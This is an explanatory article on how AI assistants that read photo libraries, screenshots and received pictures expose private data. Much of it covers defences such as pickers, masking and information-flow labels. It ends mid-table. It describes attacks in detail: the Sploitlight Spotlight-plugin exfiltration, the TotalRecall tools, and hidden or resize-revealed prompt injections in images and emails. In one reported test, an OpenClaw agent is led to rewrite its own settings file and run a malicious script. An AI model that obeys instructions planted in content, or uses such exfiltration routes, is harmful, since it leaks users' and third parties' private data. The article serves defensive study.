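Meta's stated reason is that many people take pictures they never share, because they doubt the photos are good enough or lack the time to make something of them. It says people must opt in, can stop at any time, and decide what to post. Meta also has a commercial interest, since people have been posting less, as Social Media Today notes. BGR advised readers to refuse because a camera roll may hold intimate pictures, photos of children and screenshots of private information. AppleInsider gave similar advice and cited Meta's record of storing user passwords without encryption. Neither offered evidence that Meta had trained models on private camera-roll photos. Their stronger argument is that users hand over an open-ended stream of pictures and have to trust Meta's description of what happens to the pictures.

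On November 14, 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million over the way the older feature worked on Android. Facebook showed users a notice inviting them to "enable other features", then asked once for gallery access for several functions with different purposes. *Facebook may have access to your entire photo gallery* (Bradbury, 2026) reports the authority's view that this did not make clear that users were also authorising suggestions from their camera roll, which were on by default. The authority relied on a European rule that protects data on a person's phone, and *Meta fined $887 million in Italy over Android gallery photos and videos* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes its requirement of "free and informed consent".

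The permission let the app read the whole archive and its metadata. Business Today's *Italy fines Meta $887 million over Facebook’s access* reports that neither users nor the authority could verify exactly what Facebook had used. The often-repeated figure of 20 million people is the number of Android users in Italy, so it is closer to an upper limit than a count of those affected.

Meta has 60 days to turn the feature off by default and ask for separate consent, including from people who have already granted access to their gallery. CNA's *Italy fines Meta US$887 million over Android users' data access* reports that Meta will appeal, calling the fine disproportionate and saying that users must grant the permission on their phone and can change it at any time. Users do control the permission, but the authority objects that granting it did not amount to agreeing to this use. The investigation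 did not look at AI training, and the authority has reserved the right to examine the cloud feature separately. The cloud feature already has its own prompt, as the authority demanded for the older feature, but it sends Meta much more data.

An assistant could easily repeat the older feature's problem. A user might grant full access so the assistant can find a receipt, and the developer might later add a feature that searches the same library for birthdays or health problems. The phone would not ask again, because the permission allows access to the photos for any purpose.

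### Finding a receipt every week for a year

Suppose the user with 12,000 photos takes 80 more each week, including one of a receipt that the assistant has to enter on a form. After a year, the library holds 16,160 photos, including 4,160 new ones, 52 of which are receipts.

| Arrangement | Who finds the receipt | Photos the app can read during the year | Photos it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
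| Picker each week | The user | 52 | 0 |
| Limited access, selected once in the first week | The assistant, but only in the first week | 80 | 79 |
| Limited access, with each week's photos added | The assistant | 4,160 | 4,108 |
| Full access | The assistant | 16,160 | 16,108 |

With the picker, a user can find one recent receipt in a few seconds. Android's picker also has its own search, which runs in the system's window, so the app doesn't receive the results. Android Authority's *Android's Photo picker may finally fix its biggest missing feature* (2026) reports that a test version of Android lets users delete the history of these searches. The picker works badly for a request such as "add up what I spent on taxis in March", because the user would have to find every receipt, and the total would be wrong if they missed one. It also doesn't work for an assistant running overnight, when the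 user isn't there to select photos.

The selected set is out of date within a week. In the second row of the table, the assistant misses 51 of the 52 receipts, and the user may not realise why. Adding each week's photos fixes that, but the user has to select 80 photos a week to avoid finding one. Adding only the receipts makes more sense, but by then the user has already found them and could have used the picker. Limited access works better when an assistant needs the same photos repeatedly, such as pictures of a house that someone is selling.

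Of the arrangements in the table, only full access can handle "find the receipt" every week without further help, but more than 99% of what it exposes is unrelated to the task. Neither the iPhone nor the Android photo prompt offers full access for a single task, so a user who wants that has to grant it for one job and withdraw it afterwards. The setting is under Privacy & Security, then Photos, on an iPhone and among the app's permissions on most Android phones. The assistant can still read everything while the job lasts, and few people are likely to change a setting twice a week.

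Changing the phone's permission also does not affect other copies of the library, including any online copy the user has connected to an assistant. Gemini users, for example, can connect Google Photos.

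## Thumbnails, temporary files and search indexes

Phones and computers also copy photos on their own, usually without telling the user. If the user deletes the shop receipt from the photo library and withdraws the assistant's permission, the device may still hold a thumbnail, the text from the picture, and a record of where and when the user took it. Another copy may be on the servers of the company that runs the assistant. Each derived copy has its own access rules and lifetime, which may differ from the original's.

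Many of these copies exist for speed. The Eclectic Light Company's *Caches and purging in macOS Tahoe* (2026) gives the example of scrolling through a folder of images on a Mac. Drawing every preview each time would be slow, so macOS makes each one once and keeps it in a cache, in memory and on disk. Each part of the system and each third-party app manages its own cache, so a user who wants to clear them all generally has to do so one by one.

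### What one photo leaves behind

When the user selects the receipt in the Finder, the Mac's file browser, a background service receives a request for a thumbnail. The service checks its memory cache first, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *QuickLook* (2026). Other software prepares the photo for searching. Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the printed words, so a search for "total" finds the receipt. A model may also turn the picture into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that similar pictures get similar lists. That lets a search for "restaurant bill" find a photo that doesn't contain those words.

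Sending the receipt creates more copies. An app often writes a temporary file before it uploads a picture, and if a colleague sends the receipt in a chat, the phone that receives it may store a preview for the notification.

| Copy | Where it lives | Who can read it | What happens when the original goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail on a Mac | A hidden cache on the startup disk | Since 2018, macOS itself but not other apps | It can stay until macOS clears it |
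| App's temporary file | The app's private folder or a shared one | That app, or in a shared folder possibly any program the user runs | It stays until the app or the system deletes it |
| Extracted text in the Mac's search index | Index files on the disk | The search service, which answers other programs' queries | The service updates the index when it learns of the change |
| Faces, places and labels on a Mac | Databases inside the photo library | Apps that the user has let into the library | Details of recently deleted photos may remain |
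| Snapshots and vectors in Microsoft's Recall | An encrypted store on the PC | Recall, after the user signs in | They stay until the user or a storage limit removes them |
| Notification preview on an iPhone | The system's notification database | iOS, and forensic tools with access to the phone | Until a fix in April 2026, it could outlast the app |
| Picture uploaded to an assistant | The company's servers | The company, under its own terms | It stays until the company's retention period ends |

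Withdrawing an app's permission leaves the system's own copies where they were, as well as any that the app has made.

### Thumbnails of encrypted photos

Some people keep sensitive pictures in an encrypted container, a file that works like a folder and opens only with a password. *Cache Me Outside* (Reguła, 2018) showed that looking at the pictures on a Mac could expose them, because macOS saved the names and thumbnails of files in such containers unencrypted in its ordinary cache. Locking the container did not protect the thumbnails, which were stored outside it.

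In SecuRing's *Your encrypted photos revealed in macOS cache*, the largest cached thumbnail of a 1920×1080 test photo was 336×182, about 3% of the original's pixels. Small print would be unreadable at that size, but a person or a vision model could often recognise a face or tell that a document was a passport.

Any program that the user ran could open this cache. The Eclectic Light Company's *Hidden caches in macOS* (2018) notes that the cache was always on the startup disk and that only encrypting the whole disk protected it. Disk encryption helps if someone steals the computer, but not against an assistant running while the user is logged in, because the disk is then unlocked.

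Later in 2018, Apple blocked other programs from reading the QuickLook thumbnail cache in macOS Mojave, although the system still kept the thumbnails. The Eclectic Light Company's *Mojave fixes QuickLook cache vulnerability* (2018) reports that neither administrator rights nor Full Disk Access let an app see inside the cache. Test apps found an empty folder, while the Finder showed that it held many megabytes.

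### Sploitlight and the photo library's databases

Spotlight, the Mac's search feature, has to read private files to index them. When a file changes, the kernel alerts Spotlight's indexing service, which starts a worker process. The worker loads a plugin for that type of file to extract the searchable content. Apple's sandbox stops the plugin from reading or writing any file other than the one it is indexing.

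Microsoft's *Sploitlight* (2025) describes how the company's researchers used a Spotlight plugin to read protected files. Any program could install an unsigned plugin by copying it into a folder in the user's home. The researchers made one that declared the file types they wanted, then told Spotlight to index a protected folder. The program that requested the indexing needed no permission for that folder, because Spotlight's worker read the files. The plugin couldn't save what it read to another file, so it wrote the contents in pieces to the system log, where the researchers collected them.

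Spotlight was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense because it used its own broad access on behalf of a program that lacked it. In Microsoft's demonstration, Terminal got files from the photo library without having access to Photos. A coding assistant started from Terminal could presumably have run the same commands, for example after a prompt injection. Microsoft found the flaw through its own research, not by investigating an attack.

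The most revealing files were the library's databases. According to Microsoft, they could give an attacker:

- coordinates and times for photos and videos, enough to reconstruct a person's movements
- groups of photos showing the same person, sometimes linked to a contact's name
- albums, and the participants in shared albums
- labels such as "beach", "dog" and "document"
- past searches in the Photos app
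- details of recently deleted items

Priva-See had to upload photos and run models to infer details like these, but the Mac's software had already inferred many of them. Face tags and some other details are also shared between devices on the same iCloud account, so an attacker on the Mac could learn things about the user's iPhone. Microsoft describes the databases as caches of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, but the Photos app was recording faces and places years before Apple Intelligence existed, so turning off Apple Intelligence would not necessarily have emptied the databases.

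Apple fixed the flaw on March 31, 2025, almost four months before Microsoft published the details. SecurityWeek quotes Apple's advisory, which describes "a logging issue" that Apple addressed "with improved data redaction". That description covers only the log, which Microsoft wrote it had chosen from several ways to get the contents out.

### Message previews that outlasted the app

Signal encrypts messages in transit, but the receiving phone has to decrypt a message before it can show a preview. In April 2026, 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* described FBI testimony at a trial over an attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas. According to people who heard the testimony, agents had recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone. The defendant had already deleted Signal, but iOS had kept the previews.

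The case shows that deleting a message, or even the app, did not delete every copy of the text. It doesn't show that an ordinary iPhone app or assistant could have read the same data, because the FBI had the phone itself and used specialised software. Apps can also attach pictures to notifications, although the report concerned messages.

Apple released a fix on April 22. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026) says that notifications marked for deletion "could be unexpectedly retained on the device" because of a logging issue, the same term Apple used for Sploitlight. According to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*, the update also removes previews that phones had already kept.

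Signal has a setting that leaves message content out of notifications, so the operating system never receives the text. This is safer than hiding notifications in the system's settings, which may change what appears on the screen without stopping the system from storing the text.

### How Microsoft rebuilt Recall

Recall, available only on Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, makes derived copies of almost everything the user sees. The 2024 version used OCR to extract text from its regular snapshots of the screen and saved it in a database. Help Net Security's *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen* reports that the database was in plain text. TotalRecall, a tool by the security researcher Alexander Hagenah, could extract the data.

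Microsoft withdrew Recall and rebuilt it, and its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the main changes. Recall is off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it from Windows entirely. It encrypts the snapshots and also the search vectors, because the vectors can carry private information too. The keys work only inside an enclave, a part of memory isolated even from the Windows kernel and administrators, where searches also run. The user has to sign in with a face or fingerprint to open Recall, and the authorisation expires after a while.

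According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall also leaves private browsing windows in the main browsers, copy-protected video, and any apps or websites that the user excludes out of its snapshots. A filter, on by default, is meant to catch passwords, national identity numbers and credit card numbers. Microsoft acknowledges gaps in these exclusions. For instance, parts of an excluded website can still appear in snapshots through the browser's history, a background tab or content embedded in another page.

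As in the first version of Recall, deleting a photo or message doesn't remove it from snapshots that show it. Users have to find and delete those snapshots separately, or wait for Recall to delete them when they reach the chosen age or storage reaches its limit. Recall lets them delete everything from one app, website or period, which helps if they remember where or when they saw the item.

### What Recall still captured

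The new version's filter did poorly at first. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* reported that, in a December 2024 test, the filter worked on two shopping sites but failed in other situations.

Avram Piltch of The Register tested it again in 2025. BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025) dates the results to August 1, and TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?* summarises them:

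| On the screen | Recall left out | Recall captured |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card form | The form with labels such as "enter payment info" | The same form without those labels |
| List of usernames and passwords | The list when it included the word "password" | The list without that word |
| Online bank account | The account number | The balance and a list of deposits |
| Photo of a passport | The whole passport | The passport partly covered by another window |

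These few cases on one laptop can't show how often the filter fails, but they suggest why. It seems to depend heavily on nearby words, and people's own notes and photos often have no labels. The passport is the most relevant example for images because its details were still readable when the filter missed them.

PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* reports that Piltch also got around the fingerprint or face check, using just a PIN to view all his snapshots from another computer. Microsoft allows a PIN as a fallback so that users with a broken sensor don't lose their data, but someone who knows or guesses the PIN may then not need the user's face or fingerprint.

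In 2026, Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that takes data after Recall has decrypted it. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* explains that Recall passes its results to another Windows program, which lacks the enclave's protection. Hagenah's tool inserts its own code into that program without needing administrator rights. Once the user opens Recall and signs in, the tool can copy snapshots and extracted text. Even without a sign-in, it can get the most recent snapshots or delete the whole database.

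Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on March 6. On April 3, Microsoft classified it as "not a vulnerability", saying that the access was consistent with Recall's intended protections and that time limits reduce the harm from malicious queries. Microsoft's position has some basis, since its 2024 description already treated Recall's user interface as untrusted, and malware running as the user can do a lot of damage anyway. But Microsoft also wrote there that the sign-in limits would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a user's authentication, which is how Hagenah's tool works. The harm is also greater than from ordinary malware, because Recall records things the user may never have saved. TechSpot quotes Hagenah's view that Recall builds "a comprehensive behavioral profile".

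An assistant that runs commands under the user's account could have much the same access as Hagenah's tool. One that runs under a separate Windows agent account should be better contained, because Recall ties its keys to the user and doesn't share snapshots between accounts.

### Why Signal and others blocked Recall

In May 2025, Signal began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) explains that Microsoft had given app developers no specific way to keep their content out of Recall. Signal therefore marked its window as copy-protected, as video services do with films, so that any screenshot shows a black rectangle.

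This blocks all screenshots, including ones the user wants, and may stop screen readers and magnifiers from working properly. Signal lets users turn the protection off after a warning. The protection also covers only the user's own computer, so it can't stop Recall on another participant's PC if that person has turned the protection off. According to Windows Central, the Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have added their own blocks.

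Signal's main complaint was that Microsoft already excluded private browsing windows by default but not private messages. The objection is reasonable, since an app's developer can usually identify private windows more reliably than a general filter can.

Microsoft is now testing a more limited approach. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, published in October 2026, describes Context Vault, a separate app that users would install from Microsoft's store. It offers a similar search but covers only what the user adds and takes no regular screenshots. This is closer to a photo picker than to full library access, and like a picker, it can't find anything the user didn't think to save.

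### What assistants keep

An assistant that sends a photo to a remote model creates a copy that can't be controlled from the device's settings. How long the copy lasts depends on the company. In late 2025, three large services generally treated an uploaded picture as part of its chat. These were their published rules for personal accounts.

| Service | Usual rule | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|
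| ChatGPT | OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days | For security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days | Up to five years for chats that the user lets Anthropic use for training, and up to two years for chats flagged as violating its rules |
| Gemini | Google deletes activity after 18 months by default, or within 72 hours if the user turns activity saving off | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

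Companies revise these periods, and agents can have different ones. OpenAI could keep deleted chats and screenshots from Operator, an early agent that used a web browser through screenshots, for up to 90 days. Courts can also override these periods. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered new chats until September.

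Assistants also leave copies on the user's own device. Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session in the user's home folder and keeps it for 30 days by default. The transcript includes tool results, so if the assistant read a letter, the text may still be there after the user deletes the letter. An agent asked to straighten a photo of a receipt may save a second picture in its working folder, and that copy stays until someone deletes it. Other programs running as the user can usually open these files, even without permission for the folder that held the original.

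### Giving copies the same limits as their source

A derived copy should carry the same access limits and lifetime as its source, so that the thumbnail of an encrypted photo stays inside the container and a notification preview disappears with its message. The rule also has to cover the programs that make the copies. In the Sploitlight case, Apple protected the photo databases with the same permission as the photos, but the data leaked through an indexer that could read everything.

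Giving a copy the same limits as its source is harder when the copy has many sources. A group of photos of the same person may draw on 400 pictures, of which an app can read only ten. The app can't use the group at all if it takes on the strictest limits of its sources, but learns about the other 390 pictures if it takes on the loosest. The software could instead build a smaller group from the ten permitted photos, though this takes extra computing. Recall's snapshots pose a similar problem, since one image may show a private chat beside a public web page.

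Shared cache folders make the rule hard to apply because a folder's permissions usually cover everything in it. A thumbnail from a locked container gets the same permissions as one from a holiday album. OpenClaw had a version of this problem because it trusted the system's shared temporary folder. One remedy is to block all apps from the folder and have a service check whether an app may read the original file before giving it the thumbnail. The check adds time to every request, and it works only if the cache records where each thumbnail came from.

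Indexes raise a different problem because software builds them before anyone makes a request. The indexer reads every photo because a future task might need any of them. Extracting text only on demand would avoid this, but at half a second per photo, searching 12,000 would take 100 minutes. An index also needs updating whenever the files change. If the user deletes a photo from an external drive on another computer, the index at home may keep the photo's text until the drive is connected again.

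Users sometimes want a copy to outlast its source. Someone who deletes a receipt after claiming the expense still needs the amount on the form, and a backup should keep at least some files after the user deletes them. A workable rule would cover the copies that software makes to do its work, but not those the user makes deliberately. In the receipt task, the assistant would keep the completed form but delete the uploaded picture, the temporary file and the extracted text when it finished. If the employer then queried the date, the user would have to supply the receipt again.

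## Pictures and attachments that come from other people

Suppose the user has lost the shop receipt, and the colleague who paid half sends a photo of it in a chat. The assistant needs the photo to fill in the expense form, but the user can't vouch for everything in it, and the colleague has no control over which software reads it.

### How a received picture reaches the assistant

WhatsApp copies received photos into the phone's photo library unless the user turns this off. Some other messaging apps save a picture only when the user asks. On a computer, browsers and mail programs usually save attachments to the Downloads folder. A saved copy has the same protection as the files around it, so anyone who can message the user can in effect add to what the assistant reads. For example, an assistant given full access to the photo library to read a receipt can also read every picture saved from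 the user's group chats.

The user may never have knowingly made that choice. They let the messaging app save pictures to the photo library, and perhaps a year later they let an assistant read that library. In Microsoft's Windows preview, the single permission for six folders also gives an agent access to strangers' attachments along with the user's own scans.

The share menu avoids most of this. The user opens the receipt, taps the share button and chooses the assistant, and the system passes on only that picture, so the assistant needs no access to the library. As with a picker, the user has to find the item first, so the menu doesn't suit a request to go through a month of messages. A picture that the user shares on purpose can also still contain text that the model follows as instructions.

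An agent connected to a group chat, as OpenClaw often is, may bypass both routes and receive pictures directly from anyone in the group.

### People who never agreed

A colleague might send the user a photo of a receipt to split a bill. If a prescription with the colleague's name on it is also in the picture, the assistant may send the prescription to a company with which the colleague has no account. The colleague sees no permission window and has no setting to change. Deleting the message later doesn't necessarily remove the copy in the user's library, and it doesn't affect a copy held by the assistant's developer. Anyone else in the picture has even less control, because they may not know the photo exists.

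Phones ask only their owner for permission, not the people who sent the pictures and attachments. Privacy researchers often judge such cases by contextual integrity, the idea that information should travel only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test of 5,873 tasks, each with a list of the sensitive information the assistant may pass on. The paper's system checks an assistant's plan before it runs. It traces where each piece of data came from and why the plan uses it, then estimates what the recipient could infer by combining it with what they already know. If the risk is too high, the system trims the plan, blocks it or asks the user.

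Across six models, the check raised the share of completed task sequences with no detected privacy violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. Letting the system ask the user when it was unsure could get more authorised tasks done, but the user then had to do some of the work. Asking the user protects third parties less well, because the user may not know how the colleague feels about sharing the prescription. It is more reliable to send less, for instance by cropping the photo to the receipt before it leaves the phone.

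### When a model obeys text in a picture

A received picture can also carry a prompt injection. Attackers already try this with written messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes emails, analysed by the security company Barracuda in October 2026, that contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox. In one example, an invoice email instructed the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent action. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

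Barracuda recommends stripping hidden text before an assistant reads an email. This is harder with a picture, which has no separate text to strip. Words in the picture may be in plain sight or too faint for a person to notice. They may also become legible only when the assistant's software shrinks the picture, so a user who checks the original sees nothing wrong. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 reports of both the faint and the resized kind, by the browser maker Brave and the security company Trail of Bits.

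Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the colleague's photo in *Repeat-After-Me*. They asked commercial models an ordinary question about an image that also contained an injected line. In one set of tests, the attacker wanted personal details from a made-up profile that the model had been told to keep secret. In another, the attacker wanted the model to request a particular tool with exact arguments. They also simulated an OpenClaw agent in a Discord chat, where a stranger tried to make it overwrite one of its own settings files.

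| Model | Revealed the personal detail | Requested the attacker's tool | Simulated OpenClaw, text only | Simulated OpenClaw, text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 32% | 100% |

The attackers could make up to 1,600 attempts for each goal, so these percentages show how often they eventually found a picture that succeeded, not the chance that a single malicious photo works. When they tuned the picture on Claude Opus 4.7 and used it on other models, the tool request succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, the researchers got a real OpenClaw agent to download and run a malicious script by sending it one picture and one message.

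Chen and colleagues also tried simple defences, such as telling the models to treat everything in an image as data. None brought the rate close to zero on all three models, even though the attackers had not adapted their pictures to the defences.

The companies have released newer models since, and at least some resist better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on browser tasks against an attacker with 100 attempts per task. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic ran a different browser test on Claude Fable 5.1, with some attacks arriving through screenshots. Without the extra safeguards, 2.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with none of the 1,100 attempts with them. But Anthropic's attackers had prepared these attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show what someone working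 directly against the safeguards could achieve.

In Anthropic's coding tests, a stronger attacker, trained on the same scenarios, succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 13% when a safeguard inspected tool results. All the successes without that safeguard came through an older model, which takes over when a safety filter reroutes a request. A user who chooses an assistant for its newest model may therefore not always get that model's resistance to attacks.

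Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model closer to what someone might run privately on a laptop, using misleading web pop-ups rather than received photos. Without defences, the model completed the attacker's goal in about 90% of runs. Attackers who knew how each defence worked and had up to ten tries still had an average success rate of about 92% against ten or eleven defensive set-ups. One screenshot detector had held the success rate of attacks on browser agents to 16%, but this rose to 81% once the attackers adapted.

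The researchers then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 77% for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. So many false alarms would make an assistant tiresome to use for ordinary browsing.

A developer can convert attached documents into images before the model reads them, since models tend to follow instructions in images less readily than typed ones. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests this defence against seven fixed attacks on ten models, and against attackers who adapt on a smaller group. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) finds that the protection depends on the model and the attack. Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer with the attacker's 78% of the time. The six models in that test kept 93–102% of their usual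 accuracy on the original questions, but Qwen fell to 62% when an answer combined two passages. The method doesn't help with photos, which are already images.

### Why narrow scope helps when the model is fooled

An instruction in a picture can steal data only if the assistant also has something worth stealing and a way to send it out. *APPA* (2026) describes the danger as the combination of private context, unvetted content and outside communication channels. Suppose the colleague's chat account has been hijacked, and the photo of the receipt tells the assistant to attach the user's passport scan to the expense form. The outcome depends on what else the session contains:

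- With the photo, the whole library and the form all open, the model can find the passport and upload it.
- With only the photo and the form open, there is no passport to upload. The model could still enter a false total.
- With the photo and the library open but no way to send anything out, the model can read the passport, but the scan stays on the device, provided that the model runs there too.

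The expense task needs both the photo and the form, so the library is the part to remove. It is easy to overlook a way for data to leak, such as the assistant's own reply in a group chat, which the attacker can read. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model revealed personal details in its answers.

Separating the three also has to last beyond one conversation. In the OpenClaw attack, the fooled agent changed a file it loads at every start, so the attacker's text returned in later sessions as part of the agent's own instructions. A session that reads strangers' pictures should therefore not have permission to change settings or long-term memory. Narrow scope also doesn't stop attacks that work through the user. In Barracuda's invoice example, the assistant only has to display a false reminder, and a person then makes the payment.

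### Keeping untrusted pictures apart from private data

One design, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) credits to the programmer Simon Willison, uses two models. A reader model handles untrusted content and has no tools. A second model has the tools but never sees that content. Applied to the receipt, it could work like this:

1. The software gives the photo to the reader, with no other data.
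2. The reader fills in fixed fields for the date, total, currency and shop.
3. Ordinary code checks that the total is a number and the date is a real date.
4. The second model asks the software to put the field called "total" into the form, without seeing its value.

If the photo contains an instruction, the worst the model reading it can do is return false values. The shop's name is the riskiest field because it can hold any text, so the second model refers to fields only by name. Sending a free-written description of the picture straight to the main model would remove this protection.

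CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, extends the idea. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, its model first writes a small program for the task, and software can then check that program for unsafe movements of data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test built around emails, files and messages, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This loss is modest, but the tasks were in text, so it could differ for photos. The design works poorly when the content determines the next step, as in "do what the note in this photo asks", because the model must plan before anything reads the note.

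Another approach labels data and has software enforce the labels. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label, one for how secret the data is and one for how much the system can trust it. A session's label combines the labels of everything the model has seen. Once the model reads the colleague's photo, the session counts as untrusted, and the software can stop the model from sending private files, even if the model decides to.

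Trust labels tend to spread until the assistant can do little work. One untrusted picture early in a conversation could block every later task in it. APPA therefore lets the assistant inspect such content in a confined side branch, without lowering the trust level of the main session. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. This is good evidence that APPA stops the attacks tested, but new ones might still succeed.

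*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to particular agents also reduces the loss. Adding agents limits how far labels spread, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent communicates with every other, three agents have three connections and ten have 45.

A system can't use labels to automatically approve a legitimate task that requires reading untrusted content, opening a private document and sending it out. For example, a landlord may send a scanned form that asks for a copy of the tenant's passport. A policy can allow an exception, typically with the user's approval, but the user then has to judge whether the form is genuine.

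The simplest arrangement is to keep received media and the private library in separate folders and let no session open both. The user either turns off automatic saving in the messaging app or sets it to save to a separate folder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes related research systems, such as IsolateGPT, which keeps each application's context separate and controls what passes between applications.

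There seems to be no published figure for how often folder separation keeps an assistant from completing a task, but the losses are easy to predict. If colleagues sent ten of the user's 52 receipts in a year, an assistant limited to the user's own photos would find only 42. A second session on the incoming folder would recover the other ten, as long as each session returned only the fields for the form. Neither session could check whether a colleague's photo and the user's own showed the same purchase, so ordinary code would have to compare dates and totals.

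Folders also sort pictures by how they arrived, which doesn't always show who wrote the text in them. A photo the user took of a flyer in the street would go into the private library, along with any instructions the flyer's author had printed on it.

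## Hiding parts of the screen before the model sees it

Folder limits and photo permissions do little to restrict an assistant that works from screenshots. Suppose the employer's expense form exists only in a phone app that other software can't connect to, so the assistant has to use the app as a person would. Its software sends a screenshot to the model, the model returns an action such as tapping a point or typing some text, and the software performs the action and takes another screenshot. When the assistant opens the photo gallery to attach the receipt, the next screenshot shows a grid of the user's recent pictures, even if the assistant has no permission to read the photo library.

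Phones can also describe a window as a list of its buttons and text, called an accessibility tree, which exists mainly for screen readers. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems that operate phones. Six used only screenshots, and four also used the tree. Screenshots are popular because they work in nearly every app and show what the user sees.

The models that do this well are usually too large for a phone, so the screenshots go to a data centre. Cen and colleagues recorded tasks that took 11.4 screenshots on average. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending a beach photo to Bob, where the screenshots may also show recent contacts, previews of other messages and unrelated photos. Pictures can reveal as much as text. In one of the paper's test apps, a search for sunglasses brought up recommendations for pregnancy and baby products.

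### Sharing one window and blocking capture

The simplest control is to share less of the screen. Recent versions of Android let the user share a single app instead of the whole screen, which leaves out notifications and other apps. macOS similarly lets the user choose which windows to share. Sharing one app would hide a message from a clinic that arrives while the assistant works, but not the other photos in the gallery or the user's earlier expense claims, because those are inside the shared app. It also suits only tasks that stay in one app. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 241 recorded tasks, 56 of which involved more than one app.

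An app's developer can also block screenshots of a window, as Signal does on Windows and many banking apps do on phones. An assistant that relies on screenshots then can't fill in a form in that app, even if the user wants it to. Blocking screenshots doesn't necessarily block the accessibility tree, so an assistant that can read the tree may still get the text of a window that looks black in its screenshots.

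Operating systems also ask the user before an app records the screen, and display a symbol during recording. Android asks for each recording session. macOS asks when an app first needs the permission, and periodically asks again about apps that bypass the window picker. But an Android app that the user has approved as an accessibility service can take screenshots without the recording prompt. The symbol doesn't show what the pictures contain or where they go, and a user who has asked an assistant to operate the phone expects to see it anyway.

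### How software edits a screenshot and uses the reply

A more precise method is masking, which means covering or replacing parts of each screenshot on the device before the model receives it. CAPED, the system that Shen and colleagues built, works roughly like this:

1. A small local model reads the user's request and lists what the task needs: an app, a subject and the kind of subject. For "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp", the list is WhatsApp, Bob and "person". This happens on the device because the request itself may be private. The remote model receives a version with a placeholder such as PERSON_1 instead of the name.
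2. For each screenshot, text recognition finds the words and a detector finds icons and pictures. Each element gets a box that marks its position.
3. The software decides what to hide by default, based on the app. It shows everything in settings and tools, hides pictures in galleries and file managers, and hides both text and pictures in messaging and health apps.
4. It then restores what the task needs. Text comes back if it matches the subject or is close to it in meaning. For a picture, a local vision model judges whether it shows the subject, and has to be at least 60% confident.
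5. It covers the remaining private elements with a solid block, and replaces names with the same placeholders as in step 1.
6. The remote model receives the edited screenshot and replies with an action, which the software carries out on the real screen.

In the last step, the model's actions need some translation. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a trusted program on the device converts these actions to work with the real values behind the placeholders. Positions may need converting too, because some models don't use the screen's coordinates. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to convert Claude's answers from a grid of 705 by 1,567 points. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the point (235, 900) becomes about (360, 1,378).

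If the model tries to tap a covered area, CAPED can ask the user whether to reveal it. This rarely happened in the experiments, and the software approved the requests automatically, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works with real users.

### How much masking removes

Cen and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from an assistant's screenshots. They invented 50 users, recorded 320 tasks in 16 Android apps, and planted 2,960 private items in the screenshots. An image generator added about a third of the items because the apps couldn't display them. Five models then tried to find the items and fill in a profile of each user with up to 25 attributes.

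GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was the most successful. It found 82.5% of the items, but another part of the paper gives 74.7%, so the exact figure is uncertain. The researchers then had a local model, Qwen3-VL-8B, pixelate private areas in three ways, and checked how often assistants still chose the right next action. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini and one assistant model, GUI-Owl-7B.

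| Screenshots | Private items found | Profile attributes correct | Right next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 82.5% | 69.5% | 80.7% |
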